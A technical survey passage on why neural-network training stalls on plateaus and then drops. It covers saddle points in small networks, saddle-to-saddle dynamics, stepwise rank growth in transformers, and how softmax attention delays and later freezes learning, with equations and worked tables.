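Some saddle points occur where the weights are not close to zero. Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari showed in *Local minima and plateaus in hierarchical structures of multilayer perceptrons* (2000) that the best solution of a smaller network corresponds to a stationary point of any larger one, where the gradient is zero.

Suppose a network with one hidden unit, vφ(ux), has reached its best fit at the weights u* and v*. The slope of the error with respect to each weight is zero there, although some error remains. Now suppose a larger network has two hidden units, both with the incoming weight u*, and their outgoing weights are pv* and (1 − p)v* for any number p. This network has the same output as the small one, and therefore the same errors. The slope for each outgoing weight is the same as in the small network, which is zero. The slope for each incoming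 weight is the old slope multiplied by p or by 1 − p, which is also zero. Since p can be any number, the single point in the small network becomes a line of stationary points in the larger one. Under mild conditions, these points are saddles.

Maleknia and Sato's two-unit tanh model, whose nearly identical units separate only slowly, derives from one that Fukumizu and Amari used. In the 2026 version, the target is 2 tanh(x), which one unit can express exactly, and the data are 100 points with or without added noise. Over two million training steps, the weights first stay for a long time near the region where the network reduces to a smaller one, then slow down again near the true function. With noisy data, they finally move to a solution that fits the noise.

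Maleknia and Sato also call the second slow stretch a saddle, but they prove that with noisy data, the weights that reproduce the true function are almost never stationary points of the training loss. Training can therefore be slow there without an exact saddle. Their main theorem concerns the solution at the end of training. The claim that saddles shape the path to that solution is a conjecture, which their simulations support.

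More precise statements are possible for networks with two ReLU units. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one such network to imitate another. The second network's weight vectors, v₁ and v₂, have length 1 and are at most 90 degrees apart. The inputs are random and equally spread in all directions, and all outgoing weights stay fixed at 1.

The fixed outgoing weights remove the plateau at the start, because no small factor multiplies the gradient of the incoming weights. Both units first turn towards the direction half-way between v₁ and v₂, where each alone correlates most strongly with the target. By the time they have grown enough to affect each other's errors, they point almost the same way and are close to a saddle. If v₁ and v₂ are at right angles, the loss at this saddle is about 13 percent of the starting loss. To remove the rest, one unit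 has to turn towards v₁ and the other towards v₂, but the difference between them is tiny at first.

Li and colleagues prove that every point where the gradient is zero and neither unit has zero weights is either a perfect solution or a saddle with a downhill direction. Training from typical starting weights therefore never gets stuck on the plateau permanently. They also prove that, for one structured way of choosing the starting weights, the escape time grows at most logarithmically with the number of inputs.

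### From one saddle to the next

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) combine these observations into a general account of staircase-shaped training. They extend Fukumizu and Amari's construction from hidden units to convolutional kernels and attention heads, which they also call units. For networks with linear or ReLU units, they find additional embedded points, where a second unit can be, for example, a scaled copy of the first instead of an exact one.

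In this account, training moves between saddles along *invariant manifolds*, which are sets of weight settings that gradient flow never leaves once on them. For example, two identical units stay identical, two ReLU units with proportional weights keep them proportional, and a unit whose weights are all zero usually stays at zero. On such a set, a wide network behaves like a narrower one. A suitable small push away from a saddle with one effective unit puts the network on a manifold with two effective units, and training then takes it to a stationary point there. If fitting the data takes more than two units, that point will typically be another saddle.

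Zhang and colleagues prove that the embedded points and the manifolds exist in both deep and shallow networks, but not that training from small random weights follows these routes. For training to follow them, one group of weights has to grow far ahead of the others during each plateau. Zhang and colleagues identify two reasons why this might happen.

#### Separation caused by the data

In a two-layer linear network, all units share the same growth rates, which are the singular values of the input-output correlation. Suppose the two largest are s₁ and s₂, and the weights start at size ε. When the weights along the leading direction reach size 1, those along the second direction have reached about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). If s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0.5, that is 0.1 for ε = 0.01 and 0.01 for ε = 0.0001. All the units grow together along one direction, so the weight matrix has approximately rank one.

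#### Separation caused by the starting weights

The second reason applies when a unit's output depends on the square of its incoming weights, as in linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer without the softmax, where the key and query weights multiply each other. Growth then resembles dv/dt = v², whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t). If two units start at 0.01 and 0.008, the second is only at 0.038 when the first reaches 1, at time 99. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the second would be at 0.8 when the first reached 1. Small random differences at the start are therefore enough to make the units learn one after another.

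Zhang and colleagues used simulations to test the different predictions of these two mechanisms. Making all singular values equal removed every plateau except the first in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention. Adding attention heads also shortened them, because the largest starting values lie closer together when there are more random values. Widening the linear network had little effect.

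#### Theorems and heuristics

The growth results hold for simplified equations, which approximate training only while the weights are close to the first saddle. For the later saddles, Zhang and colleagues rely on the same reasoning and on simulations. They conjecture that the results extend to deep networks and to higher powers of the weights. They say the full path from saddle to saddle has been proved only for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights, and only as the starting weights shrink to zero.

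Some evidence from real data comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. The loss fell in two steps, and one more singular value of the first-layer weights grew at each step. In the linear network, the singular value that governs the second plateau is 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1, but only 1.38 for 3 and 5. Under the product model, with similar starting strengths, the wait for the second mode would be almost three times as long for 3 and 5. Their plateau was longer, and across four pairs of digits the plateau lengths were roughly consistent with the singular values.

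Tanh networks fit the account less well. Near zero, tanh is almost linear, so small starting weights first grow along one direction, as in a linear network. But tanh units with proportional weights don't keep them proportional once the weights are large, so nothing brings the network to the next saddle. In simulations with 50 tanh units, the theory stopped predicting the weights after the first drop in the loss.

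Chen, Luo and Wang (2024) proved in *On Multi-Stage Loss Dynamics in Neural Networks* that very wide networks with tanh-like units have a second plateau. They consider m units whose weights start at a typical size of m^(−a), where a > ½, and a target whose correlation with the input has strength 1. The weights grow roughly like e^t. Together, the m units produce a sizeable output once each weight reaches about m^(−½), so the first drop in the loss ends after a time close to (a − ½) ln m. The second plateau lasts longer than any fixed multiple of ln m once the network is wide enough.

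Width probably explains the difference from the simulations with 50 units. In a very wide network each unit contributes little, so every tanh can stay in its linear range while the network settles near the best linear fit. Chen, Luo and Wang give a heuristic explanation of how the network eventually leaves this second plateau.

### Transformers that gain rank in steps

An attention head also contains products of small weights. Its scores depend on the product of the key and query matrices, and its output on the product of the value and output matrices. In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023), Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues use these products to prove that a simplified transformer learns in stages.

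In the simplified model, all four matrices are diagonal, so each diagonal entry of a product is one number times another, uᵢvᵢ. Training changes only the attention weights, which start at a small size ε. Each pair (uᵢ, vᵢ) grows exponentially at its own rate gᵢ, which depends on how quickly the loss falls as uᵢvᵢ grows. A pair takes a time of about ln(1/ε)/gᵢ to become large, the same as in the product model when λ = gᵢ. The pair with the highest rate becomes large first, while the others are still negligible.

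The first pair then settles, which changes the growth rates of all the others. They continue from the sizes they have reached, and the next stage ends when one of them becomes large. Each stage is thus a plateau, with a length proportional to ln(1/ε), followed by a short drop. In each stage, at most one product matrix in one head increases in rank, by at most one. In a toy example with a single head, the stages were already visible at ε = 0.01.

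The proof assumes gradient flow, smooth activation functions and no ties between pairs, as well as diagonal matrices and tiny starting weights. It also assumes that the weights settle at a finite point at the end of each stage. This last assumption excludes cross-entropy without regularisation, the usual loss for language models, because the weights may grow forever.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also tested ordinary transformers that violate these assumptions. They trained vision transformers on three image datasets and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, using Adam, cross-entropy loss and full matrices. Since the random starting matrices already have high rank, they measured the *stable rank* of the change in the matrices since the start of training. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so singular values of 1 and 0.5 give 1.25. The stable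 rank of the change rose gradually during training and stayed low compared with that of the starting matrices. In a vision transformer with six layers, the effect was stronger when the starting weights were smaller.

These experiments support the broader claim that attention weights first change along a few directions and later along more. They are weaker evidence that this happens in separate stages, each adding one direction. Stable rank is a smooth quantity, and the reported curves average it over all the heads in a layer, so a gradual rise is consistent with many small steps or with none.

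### What shortens or removes a plateau

#### Larger starting weights

In the product model, the speed 2s(λ − s) is highest when s is half of λ, so a network that starts at or above that point only slows down. For λ = 1, two equal starting weights of at least 0.71 are enough. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that larger random starting weights shortened the plateaus and passed the saddles at a greater distance.

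They also built an exception, a linear network that starts with large weights of low rank plus a small random disturbance. This puts it far from any saddle but close to an invariant manifold. Its loss dropped immediately and plateaued only later, so an early drop in the loss does not rule out later plateaus.

Saxe and colleagues compared two ways of choosing random starting weights for deep linear networks. Independent Gaussian weights, scaled so that signals keep their typical size, still leave most singular values of the product of the layers' weight matrices close to zero when there are many layers, so most modes start out extremely weak. Random orthogonal matrices, which rotate signals without stretching them, keep all of these singular values at 1. On handwritten digits, the learning time grew with depth for the Gaussian weights and stayed about constant for the orthogonal ones.

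#### Scaling the output

Dividing a network's output by a constant γ has much the same effect as shrinking its starting weights. In the product model, the prediction becomes uv/γ. If both weights start at 1, the scaled model is equivalent to the original with starting weights of 1/√γ, except that it trains γ times more slowly. For γ = 10,000, the starting strength is 10⁻⁴.

In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) varied γ from 0.00001 to 100,000 in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers. For large γ, the loss stayed on a long plateau and then dropped, sometimes with further steps afterward. For small γ, the networks entered the *lazy* regime, in which the weights hardly need to move to fit the data and there is no such plateau. The best learning rate at large γ grew like γ^(2/L)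 in feed-forward networks with L layers. For two layers, this means it grows in proportion to γ, which exactly cancels the slowdown in the product model but leaves the logarithmic wait.

Even while the loss was flat, the last hidden layer's representations of inputs with similar targets grew more alike. Atanasov and colleagues also found that networks with large γ usually matched or beat those with γ = 1 when trained for long enough, using only fresh data. With too few steps, however, a network with very large γ never left its plateau and appeared unable to learn.

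#### The data

Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, asked why researchers in the 1990s often reported plateaus that later networks seldom showed. They analysed a network with two sigmoid-like hidden units that learns from another network of the same form. When the inputs had the same variance in every direction, reducing that variance made the plateau longer and the loss during it lower. In a linear network, the plateau's length is inversely proportional to the variance, but in this network it grew faster than that as the variance fell.

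Networks trained on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements with an average variance of about 15.9, showed clear plateaus. Networks trained on MNIST, which has an average variance of about 0.11, did not. Yoshida and Okada suggest that the MNIST networks may have been on long plateaus at a very low loss, which are easy to overlook.

Yoshida and Okada also found that plateaus became less conspicuous when the variance of the inputs differed between directions. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that unequal singular values lengthened plateaus in linear networks. The two results concern different quantities and different kinds of plateau. Yoshida and Okada varied only the spread of the inputs, and their plateau arises because two hidden units behave alike. The singular values in the linear network measure how strongly inputs and targets are related, and differences between them create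 the wait between learning one mode and the next.

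## Why attention starts slowly and then sharpens suddenly

An attention layer multiplies several trained matrices, so it can stall near a saddle point just as a two-layer network can. If the layer uses a softmax, its gradient also contains the derivative of the softmax, which can be tiny when training begins. Both effects produce a plateau followed by a jump, but they depend very differently on context length.

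### The derivative of the softmax

Let a be one token's score and R the sum of exp(score) over all the other tokens. The token's attention weight is α = e^a/(e^a + R), and the quotient rule gives

dα/da = e^a × R/(e^a + R)² = α(1 − α)

The derivative of a token's attention weight with respect to its own score peaks at 0.25, when the token has half of the attention, and falls towards zero on both sides, like the derivative of the sigmoid. For a token with 99 percent of the attention, it is 0.0099. When attention is spread evenly over T tokens, each derivative is about 1/T, or 0.002 for 512 tokens. With only 4 tokens it is 0.19, so evenly spread attention is a problem only in long contexts.

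If T − 1 tokens have the same score and one token's score is higher by Δa, that token's attention weight is exactly σ(Δa − ln(T − 1)). When 512 tokens all have equal scores, each behaves like a sigmoid unit at z = −6.2, where the sigmoid is nearly flat.

The gradient of a score contains another factor that can vanish. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, study a layer that averages trained vectors with softmax attention. Under gradient flow, their equations amount to

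speed of score i = αᵢ × (gᵢ − average g)

Here gᵢ is how fast the loss would fall if the layer's output contained more of token i's vector, and the average weights each token by its attention. If all the vectors are equally useful, the scores don't change, however attention is distributed.

### A task with one relevant token

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which both of these factors start out small. Each input is a sequence of T random vectors with d entries each, and the target is a fixed matrix W* times the last vector. The model averages the vectors with softmax attention, using one trained score per position that is the same for every input. It then multiplies the result by a trained matrix W. Training therefore has to find W* and move all the attention to the last position.

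They start from W = 0 and equal scores, and assume that the columns of W* have length 1. Two numbers then describe the whole of training. One is the attention gap Δa, the difference between the last position's score and the score of any other position. The other is the output weight w, which measures how far W has grown in the direction of W*. It starts at 0 and should reach √d. If α is the attention on the last position, gradient flow gives

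dw/dt = α(√d − αw)/d − (1 − α)²w/(d(T − 1))

dΔa/dt = α(1 − α) × [w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α)w²/(d(T − 1))]

The factor √d − αw is the output error. The terms divided by T − 1 come from the irrelevant vectors, which act as noise. These terms stay small during the plateau.

At the start, the output weight w is 0, so the bracket in the second equation is 0 and the attention gap Δa doesn't change. The output is zero wherever the attention goes, so shifting attention cannot reduce the loss. But w does grow, at a speed of 1/(√d·T), because uniform attention lets through a little of the relevant vector. Once w has grown, more attention on the last position lowers the loss, and Δa starts to rise. This raises α, which makes w grow faster, which in turn makes Δa rise faster.

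Solving the two equations numerically for d = 64 and T = 512 gives the following course:

| Time | w (target 8) | Δa | Attention on the relevant token | Fall in the loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 2,020 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,650 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.3% | 0.08% |
| 5,050 | 2 | 2.1 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 5,270 | 3 | 4.5 | 15% | 11% |
| 5,300 | 4 | 6.7 | 60% | 51% |

The loss takes over 5,000 time units to fall by 1 percent, and then drops by half within about 200. By the time of that first 1 percent drop, w has already covered a quarter of the distance to its target. Anyone who recorded w during training would see steady progress while the loss looked flat.

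### How long the plateau lasts

Close to the start, w and Δa are small and the equations become almost linear. With k = 1/(√d·T), they are

dw/dt = k(1 + Δa)  and  dΔa/dt = kw

The solution is w = sinh(kt) and Δa = cosh(kt) − 1. At first w grows like kt and Δa only like (kt)²/2, which confirms that attention lags behind. From this solution, Zucchet and colleagues calculate how long the loss takes to fall by a fraction ε:

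escape time ≈ (√d·T/2) × ln(ε√d·T)

The square root in √dT covers only d, so the expression means T√d. The plateau lengths measured in simulations confirm this, fitting 1.51 × T^0.99 × d^0.49 almost perfectly. If the root covered both quantities, both exponents would be near 0.5.

The formula is much better at predicting how the plateau scales than how long it is. Zucchet and colleagues measured the time until the loss had fallen by 80 percent, so ε is 0.8:

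| d = 64 | T = 256 | T = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula from the linear equations | 7,600 | 16,600 |
| Law fitted to the simulations | 2,800 | 5,600 |

The formula overestimates the wait by a factor of about three. (The derivation in the paper's appendix has 2ε inside the logarithm, which makes the estimate slightly longer still.) The estimate is too long because the linear equations stop being accurate well before the loss visibly falls. While α is small, it is close to e^Δa/T, so attention grows exponentially with the gap, but the linear equations replace this exponential with a straight line.

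Keeping the exponential gives a better estimate. If we neglect the noise and the shrinking error, the equations become dw/dt = k·e^Δa and dΔa/dt = kw·e^Δa. Dividing one by the other gives dΔa/dw = w, so Δa = w²/2 and

dw/dt = k × e^(w²/2)

This growth is so much faster than exponential that w would become infinite in a finite time, √(π/2)/k, or about 1.25 × √d·T. This gives 2,570 and 5,130 for the two cases in the table, within 10 percent of the fitted law. The formula has no logarithm, which agrees with the fitted exponents. Doubling T doubles the wait, while the linear formula would multiply it by 2.2.

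The wait before the jump hardly depends on the starting weights, unlike the wait in the product model, because evenly spread attention changes w from the first step. Context length and data dimension therefore determine when the jump happens. The calculation assumes W = 0, but when Zucchet and colleagues trained the model with random starting weights and small random batches, the reduced equations still matched the loss, the attention and w quite accurately.

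### Repetition, full transformers and recall

If the relevant vector appears B times in the sequence instead of once, it starts with B times as much attention. The theory then predicts a plateau 1/B as long. In simulations, plateau length scaled with B with a fitted exponent of −0.99, close to the predicted −1.

Repetition across training examples shortens the plateau in a different way. Suppose one particular vector replaces the relevant vector with probability p. W then learns sooner how to treat that vector, so shifting attention starts to reduce the loss earlier, which speeds up the rest of learning. In theory, the plateau shortens by a factor of √(p²d + (1 − p)²). For d = 64 and p = 0.5, this cuts it to a quarter. The gain is temporary because the rarer directions of W learn more slowly afterwards.

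Zucchet and colleagues then used Adam to train an ordinary transformer with two layers and four heads on a more realistic version of the task, in which the relevant vector appeared at random positions with a marker attached. The loss again dropped suddenly after a plateau, but the plateau length now followed 0.76 × d^1.29 × T^0.80. Doubling the context lengthened the plateau by a factor of 1.7, compared with 2 in the toy model, and doubling the dimension lengthened it by 2.4, compared with 1.4. The toy model therefore correctly predicts the direction of each effect, but not the exponents.

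Part of the difference came from the task. When the relevant vector was always in the same place, the exponent of T fell to about 0.3. The exponent also depended on the optimiser. In a transformer with one layer and one head, it was 1.07 with plain stochastic gradient descent and 0.57 with Adam. On the hardest versions of the task, Adam was almost 100 times as fast. We would expect this if small gradients cause the plateau, since Adam partly compensates for them.

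The last test was associative recall, in which the model receives a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys and has to output the matching value. Transformers usually solve this with an induction head, which needs sparse attention in two layers. There was still only one jump, and both attention patterns formed at the same time. The time to reach 5 percent accuracy grew as the number of pairs to the power of 2.25, so doubling the pairs made it almost five times as long. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent is so high because each pattern's progress depends on the other's, but they did not test this. Repetition within the context sped up learning by up to a factor of 4, but too much of it led the models to shortcuts, such as outputting the most frequent value, which fail on data without repetition.

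### Competition between tokens and between heads

In the task with one relevant token, attention has to become sparse because only one vector matters. Varre and colleagues show that it becomes sparse even when the task doesn't require it. They train both the scores and the vectors of their layer, so many attention patterns could fit the target. The scores start equal, and one vector happens to be slightly more useful than the rest. They prove that with logistic loss this vector remains the most useful, the differences in usefulness keep growing, and its share of the attention tends to 1.

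Varre and colleagues attribute this to training the scores and vectors together rather than to the softmax alone. The more useful vector gets more attention, which gives it a larger gradient. The softmax still matters, because without it the model is a linear network, which does not favor a single token.

A layer with several heads has to learn several patterns. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained transformers on sequences in which the next token depends on three groups of earlier positions, with some groups having more influence than others. All the heads began by spreading their attention evenly, then shifted together to the most influential group. Later, one head shifted to the next most influential group, and then another shifted to the last.

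Yüksel and colleagues tested what the network had learned at each stage by comparing it with transformers that could see only the nearest 4, 8 or 12 positions. Its predictions came close to those of each restricted transformer in turn, so it must have learned where to attend and how to use what it found there at about the same time, as in the two equations for w and Δa. In a simplified version, smaller random starting scores slowed learning. When all the heads started exactly alike, they stayed alike and never progressed beyond the first pattern.

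### Eureka moments in image transformers

Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2024), in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, attribute plateaus that can last hundreds of epochs to the softmax. Each of their images has a handwritten 1 or 2 in the top-left and bottom-right quarters, and a picture of clothing in each of the other two. If the digits match, the correct answer is the garment at the top right. Otherwise, it is the one at the bottom left. The loss depends only on the answer, so the network gets no direct feedback on whether it compared the digits correctly.

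Transformers quickly learned to classify clothing and then guessed which garment to name, which gives an accuracy of 40 to 55 percent. In 7 of 10 runs, accuracy later jumped to about 90 percent, on average at epoch 207. The other three did not improve in the 300 epochs of training. ResNets, convolutional networks without attention, solved the task at about epoch 3 in every run.

Hoffmann and colleagues examined a transformer that had failed. Simple classifiers could identify each digit from any layer, but could not tell whether the two digits matched, so the network had the information but wasn't combining it. Attention went mostly to the clothing and was low and even over the digits. In the first layer, the gradients of the key and query matrices, which produce the attention scores, were 3 to 10 times smaller than those of the value matrix. This fits the softmax derivative, which multiplies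 the gradients of the keys and queries but not the values.

They then changed the softmax's *temperature*, the constant by which transformers usually divide the scores before applying the softmax. It was 8 in these networks. Lowering it to ⅓ makes every difference between scores count 24 times as much. When attention is spread evenly, it also makes the gradient with respect to the undivided scores 24 times as large. Another method, NormSoftmax, lowers the temperature automatically wherever the scores vary little.

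| Version of the softmax | Runs with a jump | Average epoch of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 40 | 3 of 10 | 175 |
| Temperature 13.3 | 6 of 10 | 181 |
| Temperature 8 (default) | 7 of 10 | 207 |
| Temperature ⅓ | 10 of 10 | 67 |
| Temperature rising from ⅓ to 8 | 10 of 10 | 74 |
| NormSoftmax | 10 of 10 | 28 |

The averages leave out runs that never jumped, so training at high temperatures looks faster than it was. NormSoftmax was also far less sensitive to the learning rate. It succeeded in all 36 combinations of learning-rate schedule and random seed, while the default succeeded in 4.

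These results show that the scale of the scores strongly affects the length of the plateau, but not that the softmax is the only cause. On a harder version of the task, in which digits and clothing could swap places, the default never succeeded in four runs, temperature ⅓ succeeded once, and NormSoftmax succeeded three times, at epoch 229 on average. Rescaling the gradients of the three matrices to the same size worked in all 10 runs on the original task but never on the harder one. Hoffmann and colleagues explain that the digits still received much smaller gradients than the clothing, an imbalance that rescaling a whole matrix doesn't correct.

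The plateau was also temporary. When the default network trained for 3,000 epochs, all four runs jumped under every learning-rate schedule. On real data, NormSoftmax made a sudden improvement happen earlier in a language model trained on Wikipedia.

### Abrupt learning without a softmax

Gopalani and Hu trained a network to add neighbouring numbers. They gave it linear attention, which has no softmax, to rule out vanishing softmax gradients as the cause of abrupt learning. The network's loss still plateaued and then dropped suddenly, so abrupt learning doesn't need a softmax.

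Gopalani and Hu measure attention's progress as the share of attention on the useful positions, using absolute values because linear attention weights can be negative. This measure rises before the loss drops, which suggests that attention is holding learning back but doesn't prove it. They tested this directly by changing the attention weights during training.

Multiplying the attention weights on the useful positions by 10 made the network converge sooner, whether the multiplication began at the first step or during the plateau. Multiplying them by 0.5 or 0.2 delayed convergence. The plateau disappeared when the embeddings and attention scores were fixed at their final values and the rest of the network was retrained from random weights. It remained when the fixed parts were instead the embeddings and output layer, or the feed-forward layer (which processes each token separately after attention).

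Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the intervention with softmax attention in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They trained transformers to predict the rows of a cellular automaton, where each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the row above. Wider rows meant longer contexts and longer plateaus, and with 512 cells per row the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When they added a bonus to the attention scores of the relevant cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every width they compared.

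They found something similar in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. They took the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that could complete a given sequence and inserted them into the previous checkpoint, leaving its weights unchanged. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads raised the probability of the correct token most of the way to its value in the later checkpoint. The rest of the earlier model could therefore nearly complete the sequence when given the right attention patterns, much as w develops ahead of Δa in the toy model. However, the 16 heads were those with the largest individual effects, so the experiment shows that better attention could have produced most of the improvement, but other parts of the model may also have changed.

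How hard a pattern is to find depends on more than context length. In another task, each output was the parity of a fixed subset of the input bits. With 16 input bits, subsets of about half the bits were the hardest to learn, while subsets of one bit or all 16 were easy. A formula based only on T and d can't account for this difference.

#### What the network does during the plateau

While the loss was flat, Gopalani and Hu's network had already learned to copy the first number, an easy part of the task. For the other positions, it mostly repeated the same token. Within about 50 training steps, roughly 80 percent of its output tokens were identical to the next one, and its internal vectors for different positions had become almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. Both the repetition and the similarity decreased as attention improved.

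Repetition seems easy to learn. When the task was to repeat the first number 16 times, the loss fell without a plateau. But copying repetition from the data can't be the whole explanation. In a task whose correct outputs never contained the same number twice in a row, the network still used only a few different numbers early in training.

Large language models go through a similar stage. Gopalani and Hu gave 100 science questions to early checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and generated eight tokens for each question. The average similarity of the final-layer vectors was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers consisted of a single repeated token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the similarity was 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. These measurements don't show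 whether slow attention causes these symptoms in large models.

### How much of the plateau comes from the softmax

Gopalani and Hu also trained a softmax version of their network, and its plateau was longer than with linear attention. We can calculate why in the model of Zucchet and colleagues by removing one difficulty at a time. The table gives the time for the loss to fall by 80 percent when d = 64 and T = 512. In the version without a softmax, the attention weights are trained directly, starting at 1/T.

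| What training has to learn | Time | Effect of a longer context |
|---|---|---|
| W and attention, with softmax | 5,320 | grows in proportion to T |
| Attention only, with softmax (W already correct) | 530 | grows in proportion to T |
| W and attention, without softmax | 65 | grows with ln T |
| W only (attention already correct) | 52 | none |

Removing the softmax leaves the product model, in which the loss still stalls and then drops. Doubling the context then adds only about 5.5 time units to the wait before the drop, whereas with the softmax it doubles the wait. The softmax can also cause a plateau by itself, because attention starts slowly even when W is correct from the beginning. The plateau vanishes only when attention is already correct, as in Gopalani and Hu's experiment.

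In this model, the softmax accounts for most of the plateau's length in long contexts, but there is a plateau even without it. The ratio of 5,320 to 65 overstates the practical difference, because the two versions may tolerate different learning rates and Adam compensates for some of the small gradients, so it is safer to compare how each wait grows with T.

The softmax may also make the change itself more sudden. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares softmax and linear attention on a task that requires copying the previous token. It examines trained networks, varying the number of training sequences rather than the training time. With softmax attention, networks attended evenly when trained on fewer than about 300 sequences, and the copying pattern appeared abruptly at about that number. With linear attention, networks trained on the fewest sequences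 ignored the context, those trained on more attended to it evenly, and the shift to copying was gradual, between about 300 and 800 sequences.

Lavie and colleagues conclude that no measurable quantity gives warning of the softmax transition. This conclusion applies across networks trained on increasing amounts of data. Within a single training run, the output weight and the attention share can both rise before the loss falls. Their theory also gives a formula for the number of sequences at which copying appears, and the formula matched the trained networks well across different sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes. For this task, the jump can therefore be calculated beforehand, even though networks trained on less data show no sign of it.

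## How attention freezes once the prediction error is small

A jump in attention slows down as the output error shrinks, because that error is a factor in the gradient of every attention score. Once the predictions are nearly right, the scores hardly change, even if attention is still spread over several tokens. Tian and colleagues showed this for a one-layer transformer in *Scan and Snap*.

### The model and its assumptions

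The last token of the sequence is the *query*. Each earlier token has an attention score that depends only on that token and the query. A *decoder* then predicts the next token, using a table of how strongly attention to one token counts as evidence that another comes next. The scores and the table both start at zero. Tian and colleagues train them directly, although in a real transformer they would be products of several matrices.

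The next token is one of K possibilities, each with its own typical context. A token is *distinct* if it occurs before only one of the K, and *common* if it occurs before several. For example, if the next token is either "barked" or "meowed", "dog" might be distinct and "the" common.

Three assumptions make the model solvable. The model has no position information, so word order doesn't matter. The sequences are very long, so each token's share of the context equals its probability. And the decoder's learning rate, η_Y, is much larger than the attention scores' learning rate, η_Z, so attention hardly changes while the decoder learns. The theorems also require the K next tokens to be equally frequent, their contexts to overlap only weakly, and the vocabulary size M to be much larger than K².

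### Scanning: which tokens gain attention

At first all scores are equal, and each token gets attention in proportion to how often it appears. The decoder learns from this mixture which tokens go with which next token. Attention to a common token makes the contexts of different next tokens look alike, so gradient descent lowers that token's score. Gradient descent also raises the score of every distinct token. Tian and colleagues prove that a common token loses attention if it is the only one. If there are several, the result requires further conditions.

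Distinct tokens also compete with each other. The gradient of a token's score contains its own attention weight, so the most frequent distinct token gains fastest. Suppose it starts with R₀ times as much attention as another distinct token and later has R times as much. Then

R² − 1 = (R₀² − 1) × χ

The growth factor χ is e raised to twice the increase in the leading token's score. When χ reaches 16, a ratio of 2 to 1 has grown to 7 to 1, but a ratio of 1.1 to 1 has grown to only 2.1 to 1. Attention therefore drops the rarest distinct tokens first.

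### How the output error ends the scan

If χ kept growing quickly, one token would soon have all the attention. Its growth depends on a coefficient γ that multiplies every change in the scores. The exact formula in the paper's appendix amounts to

γ ≈ u × output error

where u is the gap between the correct token's logit and any other token's logit. The gap measures how much the decoder has learned, so γ is again a product of the weights in the layer above and the error. At the start u is zero, and late in training the error is close to zero. After t training steps with one sequence each,

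e^u + (M − 1)u = Mη_Y t/K + 1

output error = (M − 1)/(M − 1 + e^u)

With M = 2, this is the earlier equation for a sigmoid unit with cross-entropy loss, apart from a change of time scale. For K = 10, M = 1000 and η_Y = 1, it gives the following course:

| Step | Logit gap u | Output error | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.997 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 4.9 | 0.88 | 4.3 |
| 138 | 8.6 | 0.16 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 11.4 | 0.011 | 0.13 |
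| 10,000 | 13.8 | 0.0010 | 0.014 |
| 100,000 | 16.1 | 0.00010 | 0.0016 |

Tian and colleagues date the freeze from

t₀ ≈ 2K ln M/η_Y

For K = 10 and M = 1000, t₀ is about 138 steps when η_Y = 1, 276 when η_Y = 0.5, 1,380 when η_Y = 0.1 and 13,800 when η_Y = 0.01. The proof requires that η_Y is below 1 and that the number of steps is much larger than K² (100 here), so it supports the figures for small learning rates better than the figure of 138.

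The curve is smooth at t₀, although the paper calls t₀ a phase transition. With η_Y = 1, γ peaks at step 56 and has fallen to about a third of its peak by step 138. The formula for t₀ gives the step after which a late-time approximation holds, in which γ falls roughly like (ln t)/t. It predicts the time scale of the freeze well, but attention doesn't stop changing at any single step.

Attention freezes because the prediction error is small, not because an activation function has a small derivative. The derivative of the output softmax cancels against the cross-entropy loss, and the model has no hidden units that could saturate. The softmax inside attention has a small derivative when one token has nearly all the attention, but here attention can freeze while several tokens still share it. A second factor also shrinks with the error, because the contexts overlap less as common tokens lose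 attention, which leaves less to gain from separating them further. But it falls only as 1/u², much more slowly than the error.

The weights also never stop completely. For a simplified case with one query and one common token, integrating the paper's equations gives an upper limit on the growth factor:

χ ≤ √(1 + cu²)

Here c is proportional to η_Z/η_Y. Eventually u grows like ln t, so the limit does too. Between steps 1,000 and 100,000 in the table, it rises by at most 41 percent.

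### Learning rates and experiments

The constant c explains why a slow decoder leads to sparser attention. If η_Y is four times smaller, c is four times larger, and the limit on χ is up to twice as high at the same logit gap. Reaching that gap also takes four times as long, so attention has more time to concentrate while the decoder is still making errors.

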